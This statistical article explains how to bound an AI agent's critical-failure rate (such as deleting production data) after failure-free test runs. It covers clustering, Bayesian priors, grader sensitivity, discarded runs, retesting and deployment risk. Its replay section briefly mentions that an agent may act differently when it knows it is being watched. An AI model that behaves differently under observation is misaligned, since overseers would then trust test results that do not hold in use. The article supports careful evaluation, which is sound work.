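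A shared cause can make the upper bound far too low even when the correlation it produces looks negligible. Suppose again that a setting on the model provider's servers changes from week to week, and that the agent fails in 16.8% of its runs in 19 weeks out of 20 and never in the twentieth. Its average failure rate is 16%. If the company does all 1,000 test runs in one week, there is a 5% chance that it picks the harmless week and sees no failures. The correlation between any two runs in the same week is only 0.01. Treating the 1,000 runs as one cluster therefore gives a design effect of 11, which leaves 91 effective runs and an upper bound of 3.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

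The effective number of runs works poorly here because the company drew 40 tasks independently but only one weekly setting. More tasks would not help unless the company ran them in other weeks. If nothing is known about how the setting affects the agent, even 20 randomly chosen weeks without a failure would only give an upper bound of 13.9%.

Other shared causes can be harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues warn that runs of a problem would not be independent if the provider stored and reused earlier answers, or if its service changed over time. In an extreme case, 25 runs that all receive the same stored answer provide only as much evidence as one run. The tasks may also share a grader that misses the same kind of deletion every time.

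A shared cause is harmless if it stays the same in use. All 1,000 runs used one version of the model, which is an advantage if the company keeps exactly that version, because the runs then describe the agent it will deploy. The same goes for the instructions, the tools and the time limit. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied such choices in more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and almost half came from differences between configurations. The scores measure performance rather than harm, but they give little reason to assume that a clean record would still hold after a change of configuration.

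The company can hold some shared causes fixed, for instance by staying on one model version and checking that its agents cannot reach one another. If a cause varies in use but stayed the same throughout the test, the test may provide only one independent observation of it. For example, if agents in use can find a common message board, a batch of 1,000 runs in which no board formed is one observation of whether a board forms. Similarly, if the provider will replace the model every few months, 1,000 clean runs on one version are a single observation of how safe versions are. With one observation and no further assumptions, the upper bound on the average failure rate across versions is 95%.

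## Bayesian estimates after zero failures

Bayesian methods combine the test results with what the company believed about its agent beforehand. Unlike a confidence bound, they give a probability for the failure rate itself. But the company first has to express its beliefs as numbers, and after a test with no failures, those numbers can affect the estimate more than the 1,000 runs do.

### Prior and posterior

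A prior is a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. The posterior is that distribution updated with the test results. The assessor uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior, multiplying the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability that an agent with that rate would produce those results, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

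Suppose the company knows that half of all agents like its own have a failure rate of 0.4% and the other half have a rate of 0.01%. Of the agents with the higher rate, 1.8% would complete 1,000 independent runs without a failure, compared with 90.5% of those with the lower rate. If the company's agent completes such a test without a failure, the probability that it has the higher rate is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.905), or 2%. If 99% of agents had the higher rate, that probability would be 67% after the same test result.

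### Three standard priors

A real failure rate p can take any value between 0 and 1. The most convenient priors are beta distributions, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) for two chosen numbers a and b. The probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with b increased by N. Its mean is a/(a + b + N). The 95% credible limit is the value that p is below with 95% posterior probability.

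The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After N clean runs, the posterior mean is 1/(N + 2), which is 0.10% for the company. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^(N+1), and setting this to 5% gives a credible limit of

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(N+1))

Under a uniform prior, the 95% upper credible bound on the failure rate after N clean runs equals the exact 95% upper confidence bound for N + 1 clean runs. It is about 3/N, or 0.30% when N = 1,000. Someone who accepts that prior can therefore interpret the rule of three as a 95% probability that this agent's failure rate is below about 3/N.

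The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) comes from a rule that gives the same beliefs whether the assessor works with the failure rate or a transformation of it, such as the odds of failure. The posterior mean is then 0.05%, and the credible limit is about 1.9/N, or 0.19%.

The Haldane prior (a = b = 0) has a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), whose integral is infinite. Bayesians accept such priors if the posterior has a finite integral, which here requires at least one failure and one success. After zero failures, the posterior still contains the factor 1/p, so its integral near zero is infinite and it has no mean or credible limit. Replacing both zeros with 0.001 makes the integral finite, but the posterior is useless because its 95% upper limit after a single clean run is below one in a billion trillion.

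| Prior | a, b | Posterior mean after 1,000 clean runs | 95% credible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys | ½, ½ | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Haldane | 0, 0 | None | None |
| Informative | 1, 10,000 | 0.009% | 0.027% |

The last row uses a prior from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). This prior describes an assessor who already expects about one failure in 10,000 runs. It carries about as much weight as 10,000 clean runs, so 1,000 more lower the credible limit only from 0.030% to 0.027%.

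### Conservative or candid?

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use after zero failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, who warned that cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions, describe the choice as between being conservative and being candid. They favour informative priors, which state what the assessor believes. The uniform prior doesn't describe what the company believes. It gives a 99% probability that the agent fails in more than 1% of its runs, and a company that believed this would be unlikely to consider giving the agent access to its live systems.

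In *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) defend the uniform prior for data with zero events. They argue that beta priors with parameters below 1 put so much weight near zero that they can outweigh the data. The Jeffreys prior, for example, gives rates below 0.01% a probability of 0.64% before any test, 64 times as much as the uniform prior. Its credible limit of 0.19% is also too low to serve as a 95% confidence bound, because an agent with a failure rate just above that limit would pass the company's test nearly 15% of the time.

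Even priors that honestly reflect people's beliefs can differ. Salako and Zhao describe three assessors who all expect one failure in 10,000 on average, but whose beta priors have different shapes (a = 2, 1 and 0.1). After the company's 1,000 clean runs, their posterior means would be 0.0095%, 0.0091% and 0.0050%. An informative prior is better for forecasting failures if the company can defend it with evidence, such as records from similar agents. But a reader who doubts that evidence learns little from the posterior. For a release decision that outsiders have to trust, the uniform prior is easier to defend, because the upper limit it gives is practically the same as the exact confidence bound.

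### Even odds for the next 1,000 runs

With a uniform prior and no failures in N runs, the probability that the next run fails is the posterior mean, 1/(N + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century and applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will. Laplace added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the sun's motion. Similarly, a company that has given its agent no credentials for deleting data could put the probability of a deletion far below 1/(N + 2).

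The same calculation works for several future runs. The probability that the next M runs are all clean, after N clean runs, is the average of (1 − p)^M over the posterior:

∫(1 − p)^(N+M) dp / ∫(1 − p)^N dp = (N + 1)/(N + M + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When M equals N, this is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), barely more than one half. The company's 1,000 clean runs therefore give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be clean. For the next 100,000 runs, the probability is about 1%.

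An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.10%, the posterior mean, would complete 1,000 runs without a failure 37% of the time. The predicted chance of another 1,000 clean runs is higher because the posterior includes much lower rates, which make a long clean record far more likely. That chance also depends on the prior, and is about 71% under the Jeffreys prior and 92% under the informative prior in the table.

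The even odds after 1,000 successful runs improve considerably when the prediction covers a period much shorter than the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give figures for a program that has handled 4,602 demands without failing. Under a uniform prior, it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failing, a 90% chance for the next 500 and an 82% chance for the next 1,000.

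No statistical model can extend such predictions very far, because the record contains too little information. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* about programs that developers repair after every failure. In their example, a command and control system had to run for about 70 times the average time between failures that it had achieved by the end of the run.

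### A separate failure rate for each task

The calculations above treat the 1,000 runs as independent. A hierarchical model instead gives each of the 40 tasks its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. Milletarì and Kundu use this structure for ordinary success rates, without a prior. They stress that the common distribution describes how tasks differ, not how uncertain anyone is about a particular task. A Bayesian hierarchical model adds that uncertainty through one prior for the average of the common distribution and another for its spread.

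Such models work well when some failures have been observed. They use the differences between tasks to set how far to pull each task's estimate towards the overall average, which helps most for tasks with only a few runs. When no task has failed, the data show no such differences, so the estimated spread between tasks depends on the priors.

This is easy to calculate in a simplified model that allows only an ICC of 0 or 1. Suppose the company gives each value a prior probability of 50% and puts a uniform prior on the average rate π. The probability of the clean record is (1 − π)^1,000 with an ICC of 0 and (1 − π)^40 with an ICC of 1. Averaged over the uniform prior, these probabilities are 1/1,001 and 1/41. The posterior probability of an ICC of 1 is therefore 96%.

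| Prior for the average rate | Prior probability of an ICC of 1 | Posterior probability of an ICC of 1 | 95% credible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 0% | 0.30% |
| Uniform | 1% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Uniform | 50% | 96% | 7.0% |
| Informative (1, 10,000) | 50% | 52% | 0.029% |

The rise from 50% to 96% comes from the uniform prior on the average rate, not from evidence of clustering in the trials. That prior makes high failure rates plausible, and an agent with a high failure rate can pass the test only if its failures are concentrated on tasks the company happened not to draw. The informative prior makes high rates implausible from the start, so the same record leaves the probability at 52%. The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on independence, because a 1% doubt about it raises the credible limit from 0.30% to 3.3%.

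A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. After zero failures, it has to vary the priors for the average rate and the spread together, since each prior affects what can be inferred from the record about the other quantity. It should also vary the shape of the common distribution. At an ICC of 0.48, the company's upper bound was 1.9% under a beta distribution and nearly twice that in the least favourable population.

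Bayesian methods are already used in ordinary AI evaluations. Milletarì and Kundu cite Hariri and colleagues, who rank models using credible intervals for their success probabilities. Rankings normally use many observed successes and failures, so the prior affects them much less than it affects the estimated probability of a failure that has never been observed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

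Few assessors can honestly specify a whole prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the partial beliefs they can justify, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic estimate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a robot's probability of catastrophic failure from a certain unsafe state is below 0.001.

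Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reactor's shutdown software was originally supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant. Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage was roughly that if people were reasonably confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

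Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and no other belief. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and the software always fails with probability x. The probability that the next demand fails is then

x + (1 − x) × y

With y at one in 10,000, this stays below one in 1,000 only if the doubt x is at most 0.09%. The assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in the stricter figure, a lot more than "reasonably confident". Bishop and colleagues call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until there is extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

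Suppose the company is 90% confident, before testing, that its agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, the chance that the next run fails is 10.1%. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, this worst-case chance falls to 0.10%, because the runs rule out an agent that always fails.

The company can also find the lowest confidence it should have in any limit b above 0.1%. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, where a clean record is least likely, and the other 10% just above b, since among the rates that break the limit, those make a clean record most likely. Bayes' theorem then gives

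confidence = 0.9 × 0.999^N / (0.9 × 0.999^N + 0.1 × (1 − b)^N)

After 1,000 runs with no critical failures, there is a 95% posterior probability that the failure rate is below 0.17%. The exact 95% upper confidence bound is 0.30%. The difference comes from the company's prior belief about the failure rate.

The worst prior depends on the claim. For the chance that the next run fails, it puts the remaining 10% at a failure rate of 0.20% instead of just above 0.17%. Salako and Muhammad therefore call the method's conservatism relative. An assessor who reuses the worst prior from one claim for another may no longer be conservative.

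Salako and Muhammad answer the objection that nobody believes in a prior with only two possible failure rates. They argue that the prior represents a pessimistic interpretation of the evidence, one that the assessor's beliefs do not exclude, rather than the beliefs themselves, so an assessor who finds it absurd should be able to state a further belief that rules it out.

Salako and Muhammad took a uniform prior, kept only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of failure rates, and searched for the worst prior that matched them. Claims that needed 4,602 failure-free demands under the full uniform prior then needed between about 39,000 and 52,000. Much of that increase comes from the assessor's low initial confidence that failures were rare. In these examples, the prior probability that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 was at most about one in 10,000. A company that can justify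 90% prior confidence in a low failure rate needs far fewer runs.

The company may not be able to justify even its 90% confidence, which could easily be a guess. Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two pairs of a rate and a confidence level. With conservative inference, the 0.17% limit holds whatever the rest of the prior is, but only if the 90% is right.

### Doubts about independence

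The same approach can handle an assessor who believes that the runs are probably independent but isn't sure. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the chance of failure in each run can depend on whether the previous run failed. The assessor states a probability φ that successive runs are positively correlated, meaning that a failure makes another failure more likely. In the worst case, that probability belongs to an agent whose failure rate is just above the limit b and whose runs all end the same way. Such an agent produces a clean record with probability 1 − b, however long the test. The company's formula becomes

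confidence = 0.9 × 0.999^N / (0.9 × 0.999^N + (0.1 − φ) × (1 − b)^N + φ × (1 − b))

| Doubt about independence (φ) | 95% limit after 1,000 clean runs | 95% limit after 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.25% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 13% | Over 99.9% |

With 2% doubt, the limit is 13% after 1,000 clean runs. At every level of doubt in the table, the limit becomes useless after ten times as many clean runs. Salako and Zhao report a similarly large effect for a system that passes 100,000 tests. The 99% limit on its failure rate is 0.0047% if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but 10%, about 2,000 times as high, if the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%.

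More clean runs make the company less confident because its stated belief allows the failure rate to be exactly 0.1%, and an agent with that rate would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 independent runs. The longer the clean record, the more likely it is that the runs all end the same way. A full prior that includes much lower rates only delays the problem. In Salako and Zhao's examples with full beta priors and a 5% probability of positive correlation, confidence rises with each clean test at first, then falls towards zero.

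One way to keep a long clean record from destroying the company's confidence is to justify a positive probability that the failure rate is exactly zero. With 90% confidence that deletion is impossible and 2% doubt about independence, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs is 0.11%. Salako and Zhao consider such a belief reasonable for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. An agent built on a language model is more like the car, unless something outside the model prevents deletions.

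The other way to resolve this problem is to observe a few failures. A failure among many successes proves that the runs do not all end the same way, so later clean runs can raise confidence again. This is why a clean record is unusually hard to interpret when the runs may not be independent.

The model also assumes that each run depends only on the one before it, and equally strongly throughout the test, which poorly describes 25 runs on each of 40 tasks. The company can apply the worst-case search directly to its own design, assuming that tasks are independent and that runs are independent given the task. In the worst case, failures are spread evenly over the tasks if the agent meets the 0.1% target. If it misses the target, it fails either every run of a task or none. With 90% prior confidence that the agent meets the target, the 95% limit on its failure rate is 4.3%, compared with an upper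 confidence bound of 7.2% that needs no prior belief.

Salako and Zhao point out that an unreliable system might keep passing because the tests are unrepresentatively easy or because the procedure that checks the results misses failures. More failure-free runs cannot rule out either problem, so the assessor needs separate evidence about the tasks and the grader.

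## Missed failures, discarded runs and repeated testing

Every bound so far uses the company's count of zero deletions and assumes that the grader would have recorded any deletion, that the company counted every run it launched, and that it tested the agent only once, under a definition of failure it had already fixed. If any of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate can exceed the bound even though the formula is correct.

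### Failures that the grader misses

Detection sensitivity, s, is the probability that the grader records a critical failure that occurred. If the agent fails with probability p, a run adds to the recorded count with probability s × p. Putting s × p in place of p in the formula for independent runs gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/N)) / s

or about 3/(sN). For 1,000 independent runs, the bound is 0.30% if the grader catches every failure, 0.50% if it catches 60% of them and 3.0% if it catches 10%.

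The company has to divide the bound by the sensitivity, s, because the observed rate is zero, and zero divided by 0.6 is still zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests, divides the recorded rate by the sensitivity when there are no false alarms, so it also gives zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, note that the correction breaks down at a recorded rate of zero.

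Researchers found missed failures in their own company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate recorded no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A model grader had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. Most of these defects were presumably far less serious than a deleted database, but a gate that catches none of 23 could have a sensitivity of zero, in which case no number of clean runs would bound the failure rate.

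Other graders do much better. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a model grader missed only 6 of the 260 responses a human had labelled unsafe. Performance also depends on what the grader can see. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted errors into 416 runs of agents that work with health records. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. Model graders combined with a rule-based checker that used the full record caught 97% of the inserted errors.

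### Measuring the grader

The company can't estimate the grader's sensitivity, s, from its 1,000 runs because they contain no known failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a grader's sensitivity from a small set of human-labelled outputs, then converts a target for the true failure rate into a limit on the recorded rate. The labelled set must include some failures. If nobody has seen the failure, testers usually have to plant examples of it, for example by inserting a deletion into a clean run and passing the result to the grader.

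Suppose the company plants 50 deletions and the grader catches 30. The estimate of s is 60%, but the true value could easily be lower. To keep the total error within 5%, the company can allow 2.5% for the bound on the recorded rate and 2.5% for a lower limit on s. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) splits an error allowance between exact limits in the same way. The recorded rate is then at most 0.37% and s is at least 45%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.81% instead of 0.50%.

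| Deletions planted | Caught | Lower limit on s | Bound for 1,000 independent clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 69% | 0.53% |
| 50 | 50 | 93% | 0.40% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% | 0.81% |

Because s concerns only the runs that failed, a published false negative rate can be used to calculate it only if the rate was also calculated over failures. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and interprets it as missing one violation in ten, but the figure is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses that humans checked. Its other figures imply about 195 violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them. The gap would be much larger if violations were rarer. A grader that missed five of ten failures in 1,000 runs would have a false negative rate of 0.5% by that calculation, but a sensitivity of 50%.

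False alarms can also make a grader look more sensitive than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted 300 faults in correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent. One model grader saw only the customer's request and the final reply, so it had no way to detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four such categories, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends grading both the faulty run and the clean run it came from, then subtracting the flag rate for clean runs from the rate for faulty ones. A grader that flagged none of the company's 1,000 runs clearly raises few false alarms, but only with the prompt and information it was given, so it needs the same prompt and the same kind of information when it grades the planted runs.

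When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 faults in those four categories and flagged none of 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 replies to which Mohammadi had added an invented promise. The promises were worded in only four ways. The model flagged one wording every time it appeared, but the other three only once in 42 replies combined. Planted failures can therefore be clustered too, and the limits in the table would be far too optimistic for a test that used 50 copies of the same deletion command.

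Planted failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In some of Mohammadi's faults, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the right one in its reply, so the grader could find the contradiction. A real agent on the same support desk stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. Tests for animal diseases can likewise miss more cases in the field than in experiments. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for this cattle disease had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study and 75–80% in later field trials. The survey plan assumes 80% sensitivity and requires 106 herds, but it would need 144 if sensitivity were 59%.

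Real failures from production logs lack the artificial clues, but somebody had to notice them, so the hardest ones to detect are probably missing. A cautious company would measure sensitivity on both kinds of failure and use the lower estimate.

### Asking the same grader again

A model grader that misses a deletion once tends to miss it again, so running it ten times and counting any flag as a detection helps less than it would if the answers were independent. With independent answers, a grader that misses 40% of deletions would miss the same deletion all ten times only about once in 10,000 cases.

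Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgements from seven models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the ICC between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would carry less than two independent ratings.

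If miss rates follow a beta distribution across deletions with an ICC of 0.8, all ten ratings would miss 27% of deletions. Sensitivity would rise from 60% to 73%, and the bound would fall only from 0.50% to 0.41%. Counting any flag as a detection also produces more false alarms. A majority vote avoids some of them, but Mohammadi found no measurable improvement from taking the majority of three answers from the step-checking model.

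A second grader that misses different failures is more useful. To detect deletions, for example, a script can compare the database before and after the run, without relying on a model's reading of the transcript. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks where the tool calls or the final state are enough to decide the result, and a model grader where the request has to be interpreted.

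### Imperfect tests and infected herds

Surveys to show that a country is free of an animal disease have to allow for tests that miss some infected animals and for infections that cluster in herds. Cameron and Baldock published a method for such surveys in 1998, and Kopacka sets it out in two stages in *FFD*.

For large herds, the method works as follows. Suppose a share f of the animals in an infected herd have the disease, and the survey team tests m of them. The probability that at least one tests positive is the herd sensitivity:

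H = 1 − (1 − s × f)^m

Each herd then counts as one unit, tested with sensitivity H. If a share g of herds are infected, K randomly chosen herds all test negative with probability (1 − H × g)^K. The team chooses K so that this probability is at most 5%. For smaller populations, Cameron and Baldock use a formula that accounts for drawing animals without replacement.

In Kopacka's example, a country with 15,000 herds has to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.2% of them are infected. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, and 20% of the animals in an infected herd have the disease. Testing up to seven animals per herd gives a herd sensitivity of at least 70%, so the survey needs 2,036 herds.

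The company can treat its tasks as herds and its runs as animals. To detect an agent that fails 20% of the time on 5% of tasks, it needs 62 tasks with 14 runs each, assuming a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the chance of detecting a failure in 14 runs of an affected task falls from 96% to 83%, and the company needs 71 tasks.

That figure assumes that the grader's misses are independent from run to run. But a grader that never checks a certain table will miss every deletion there. If the grader misses every failure on 40% of affected tasks and catches every failure on the rest, the chance of detection is 57%, and the company needs 103 tasks. The worst-case bound for its original 40 tasks stays at 7.2% if misses are independent, because 25 failing runs would almost never all go unnoticed, but rises to 12% if the grader misses every failure on 40% of affected tasks.

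Animal-health surveys usually follow up every positive result, so their designers can assume there are no false positives. APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health service, warns that this follow-up reduces sensitivity and that sample sizes must allow for the reduction. If the company's engineers review every flagged run and dismiss some, they are part of the grader, and the planted deletions should go through their review too.

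The veterinary approach also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. Under the standard in Cameron's *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys*, a survey starts from the hypothesis that disease is present at or above a stated level, and a country counts as infected until it has enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

### Runs left out of the count

Testers often drop runs that crash, time out or end in a state the grader can't interpret. This is harmless if the problem is unrelated to critical failures, but a critical failure can easily cause it. An agent that deletes the database may crash its own run, because every later query fails. The harness may then log an environment error, and an engineer may discard the run as invalid.

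Suppose 30 of the company's 1,000 runs crashed. Dropping them leaves 970 clean runs and a bound of 0.31%. Rerunning them until every task has 25 valid runs also discards the evidence from the 30 crashed runs, and it makes the result look even better by bringing the reported total back to 1,000.

The worst-case treatment counts every unresolved run as a critical failure. With 30 unresolved runs among 1,000 independent runs, the exact bound is 4.0%, about 13 times the bound after dropping them. One unresolved run raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.0%. For the wider population of tasks, the company can count every task with an unresolved run as failed. If all 30 crashed runs came from three of the 40 tasks, the worst-case bound rises from 7.2% to 18%.

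These figures are pessimistic, but the company can lower them by investigating the crashed runs. If it kept a copy of the database from each one, it can check whether anything was missing. A missing table shows that the run failed. An intact database shows that the run was safe only if the run would also have ended there in real use, for example because the agent reached the same time limit it will have in deployment. If the test server cut the run short, the agent might still have gone on to delete something.

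Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoOntologyBench*, avoid part of the problem by dividing successes by all launched runs, including those with tool errors or exhausted budgets. They set their rules for valid runs before starting. For a measure that excludes unreadable answers, they also report the share they could score, which was 29% for one model and 99% for another. Dividing critical failures by all launched runs could still understate the failure rate, because a crashed run would count as a run without a critical failure.

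*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* leaves unresolved runs out of the denominator and tracks coverage separately, which gives readers a fair idea of the uncertainty when violations are common. Zhang and Martinez went further. 5.8% of their ratings were unreadable, so they recalculated their error rates with those ratings counted as positive, counted as negative, and excluded. The total error rate changed by at most 6.1 percentage points. A change of that size was tolerable in their study, but it is about 20 times as large as a bound of 0.30%.

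### Testing again after a fix

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is just above 0.30%. It has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a failure, which would produce an upper bound that is too low. After each failed test, the developers apply a patch that has no effect, and the company tests the agent again with 1,000 new runs. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one clean test is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The company could then truthfully report that the released version had completed 1,000 runs without a critical failure.

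Patches fail often enough to be a concern. Zhang and colleagues reviewed new conversations after a round of fixes to their ordering agent, and several of the problems they found were old defects that had returned.

A company that plans for up to five attempts can allow a 1% chance of error in each. Keeping the bound at 0.30% then takes 1,538 clean runs per attempt instead of 1,000. If the company doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow 2.5% for the first and halve that for each later attempt. The fifth attempt would need 2,157 clean runs.

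Counting clean runs since the last failure has the same flaw as retesting. Over 10,000 runs, an agent that fails 0.3% of the time has about an 81% chance of completing at least 1,000 in a row without a failure. But stopping a test early needs no correction if the company gives up its claim after a single failure. The bound is too low only if the agent completes its first 3/p runs without a failure, where p is its true failure rate. That happens about 5% of the time, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop.

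### Which earlier runs still count

Earlier runs can still be used after a fix that only prevents harm, such as a gate that ends the run whenever the agent tries to delete something. The new failure rate can't be higher than the old one, so an upper bound for the old version also holds for the new one. But the company has to keep counting the failures that led to the fix. With one failure in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.47%. Suppose the company had planned 2,000 runs from the start, with any fix to be made at the halfway point. If the second thousand runs had no failures, it could report one failure in 2,000 and a bound of 0.24%, which is lower than the 0.30% it would get from the new runs alone.

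The company must not relabel old failures as clean because the new version would have prevented them. Suppose deletion has 1,000 different causes, each with a probability of 0.001% per run, for a total failure rate of 1%. A test of 1,000 runs would produce about ten failures, nearly all with different causes. Developers could fix those ten causes, after which none of the recorded runs would fail, but the failure rate would still be 0.99%. Relabelling the runs would give an upper bound of 0.30%, while the original ten failures give 1.7%.

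Other changes can create new failures. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses existing logs to assess a changed agent by replaying each logged run under the new rules. If the old and new rules lead to the same action at every step, the recorded outcome still applies. If a new gate would have stopped the run, only the harm before that point counts. If the gate would have refused a command and let the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would have done next. The company then has to find similar cases in the log, rerun the agent from that point or assume the worst.

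Retries made a clear difference in the tests. Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave predicted harm rates of 24% with one gate and 10% with another, but the rates in live runs were 29% and 17%. Replay also requires that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate, since an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being watched. After a change of model, there may be no logged runs to reuse. In one comparison, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs.

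### Several types of failure at once

Suppose that before testing, the company defines a critical failure as a run in which the agent deletes production data, leaks customer records or makes an unauthorised payment. If none of these happens in 1,000 independent runs, the bound of 0.30% applies to the three types combined and to each type separately, with no correction for making several claims. No single type can be more frequent than the three combined, so if any individual bound is too low, the combined bound is too low as well, which happens in at most 5% of tests.

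But the grader may detect some types of failure better than others. All the missed failures could be of the type it detects worst, so the company should divide the bound by the lowest of the three sensitivities.

The company needs to correct its bounds if it makes a separate claim about each type of failure that happens not to occur. Suppose there are ten types, which occur independently, each at a rate just above 0.30%. There is a 40% chance that at least one type won't appear in 1,000 runs, and the company would then set its bound too low. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, the company can allow a 0.5% chance for each type, which raises the individual bounds to 0.53%.

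Choosing the definition of a critical failure after seeing the results is worse, because the number of possible definitions has no limit. Testers could exclude deletions that engineers reversed, then leaks that stayed inside the company, and eventually reach zero failures with any agent, so the zero would be no evidence that the agent being tested is safe. Zhao and colleagues warn that a company could choose its definition of loss to favour approval, and recommend declaring the definition and the decision rule before anyone reads the results.

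## From a test bound to risk in deployment

An upper bound applies to the failure rate per run, but a deployed agent makes many runs. With a bound of 0.30%, the company could expect up to 3,000 deletions in a million runs. With 7.2%, the bound for a wider population of tasks under any clustering, it could expect up to 72,000. The true number may be far lower in both cases. To lower the bound to one expected deletion in a million runs, the company needs about three million independent runs without a failure.

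### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

For a failure as serious as losing the live database, the company may care less about the expected number than about whether it happens at all. If M runs each fail independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^M

At a failure rate of one in a million, a million runs produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of at least one. After 1,000 clean test runs, the rate could still be 0.30%, and at that rate the chance of a deletion passes 5% after 17 deployed runs. To keep that chance below 5%, the company needs about 58 clean test runs for every run it plans to make.

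Clustering affects the chance of at least one failure but not the expected number, which is the sum of the runs' individual chances. Suppose the agent's failure rate is 0.1% and the company gives it 400 jobs, each repeated 25 times. The expected number of failures in these 10,000 runs is ten. If the runs are independent, at least one failure is practically certain. If the agent instead always fails on 0.1% of jobs and never on the others, there is a 67% chance of no failures and a 33% chance of at least 25.

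Which of these is worse depends on how the damage grows with the number of deletions. If every run works on the same database, the first deletion does most of the harm, so a 33% chance of a deletion is better than near certainty. If each run serves a different customer, 25 deletions at once may be more than the engineers can repair.

A company can also set a target failure rate based on how many runs it plans in deployment. Littlewood and Strigini apply this reasoning to civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that limit means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. If the company accepted the same 10% chance over a million runs, its target would be about one failure in ten million runs, and it would need 28 million clean runs to demonstrate that rate.

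### Very low rates in software testing

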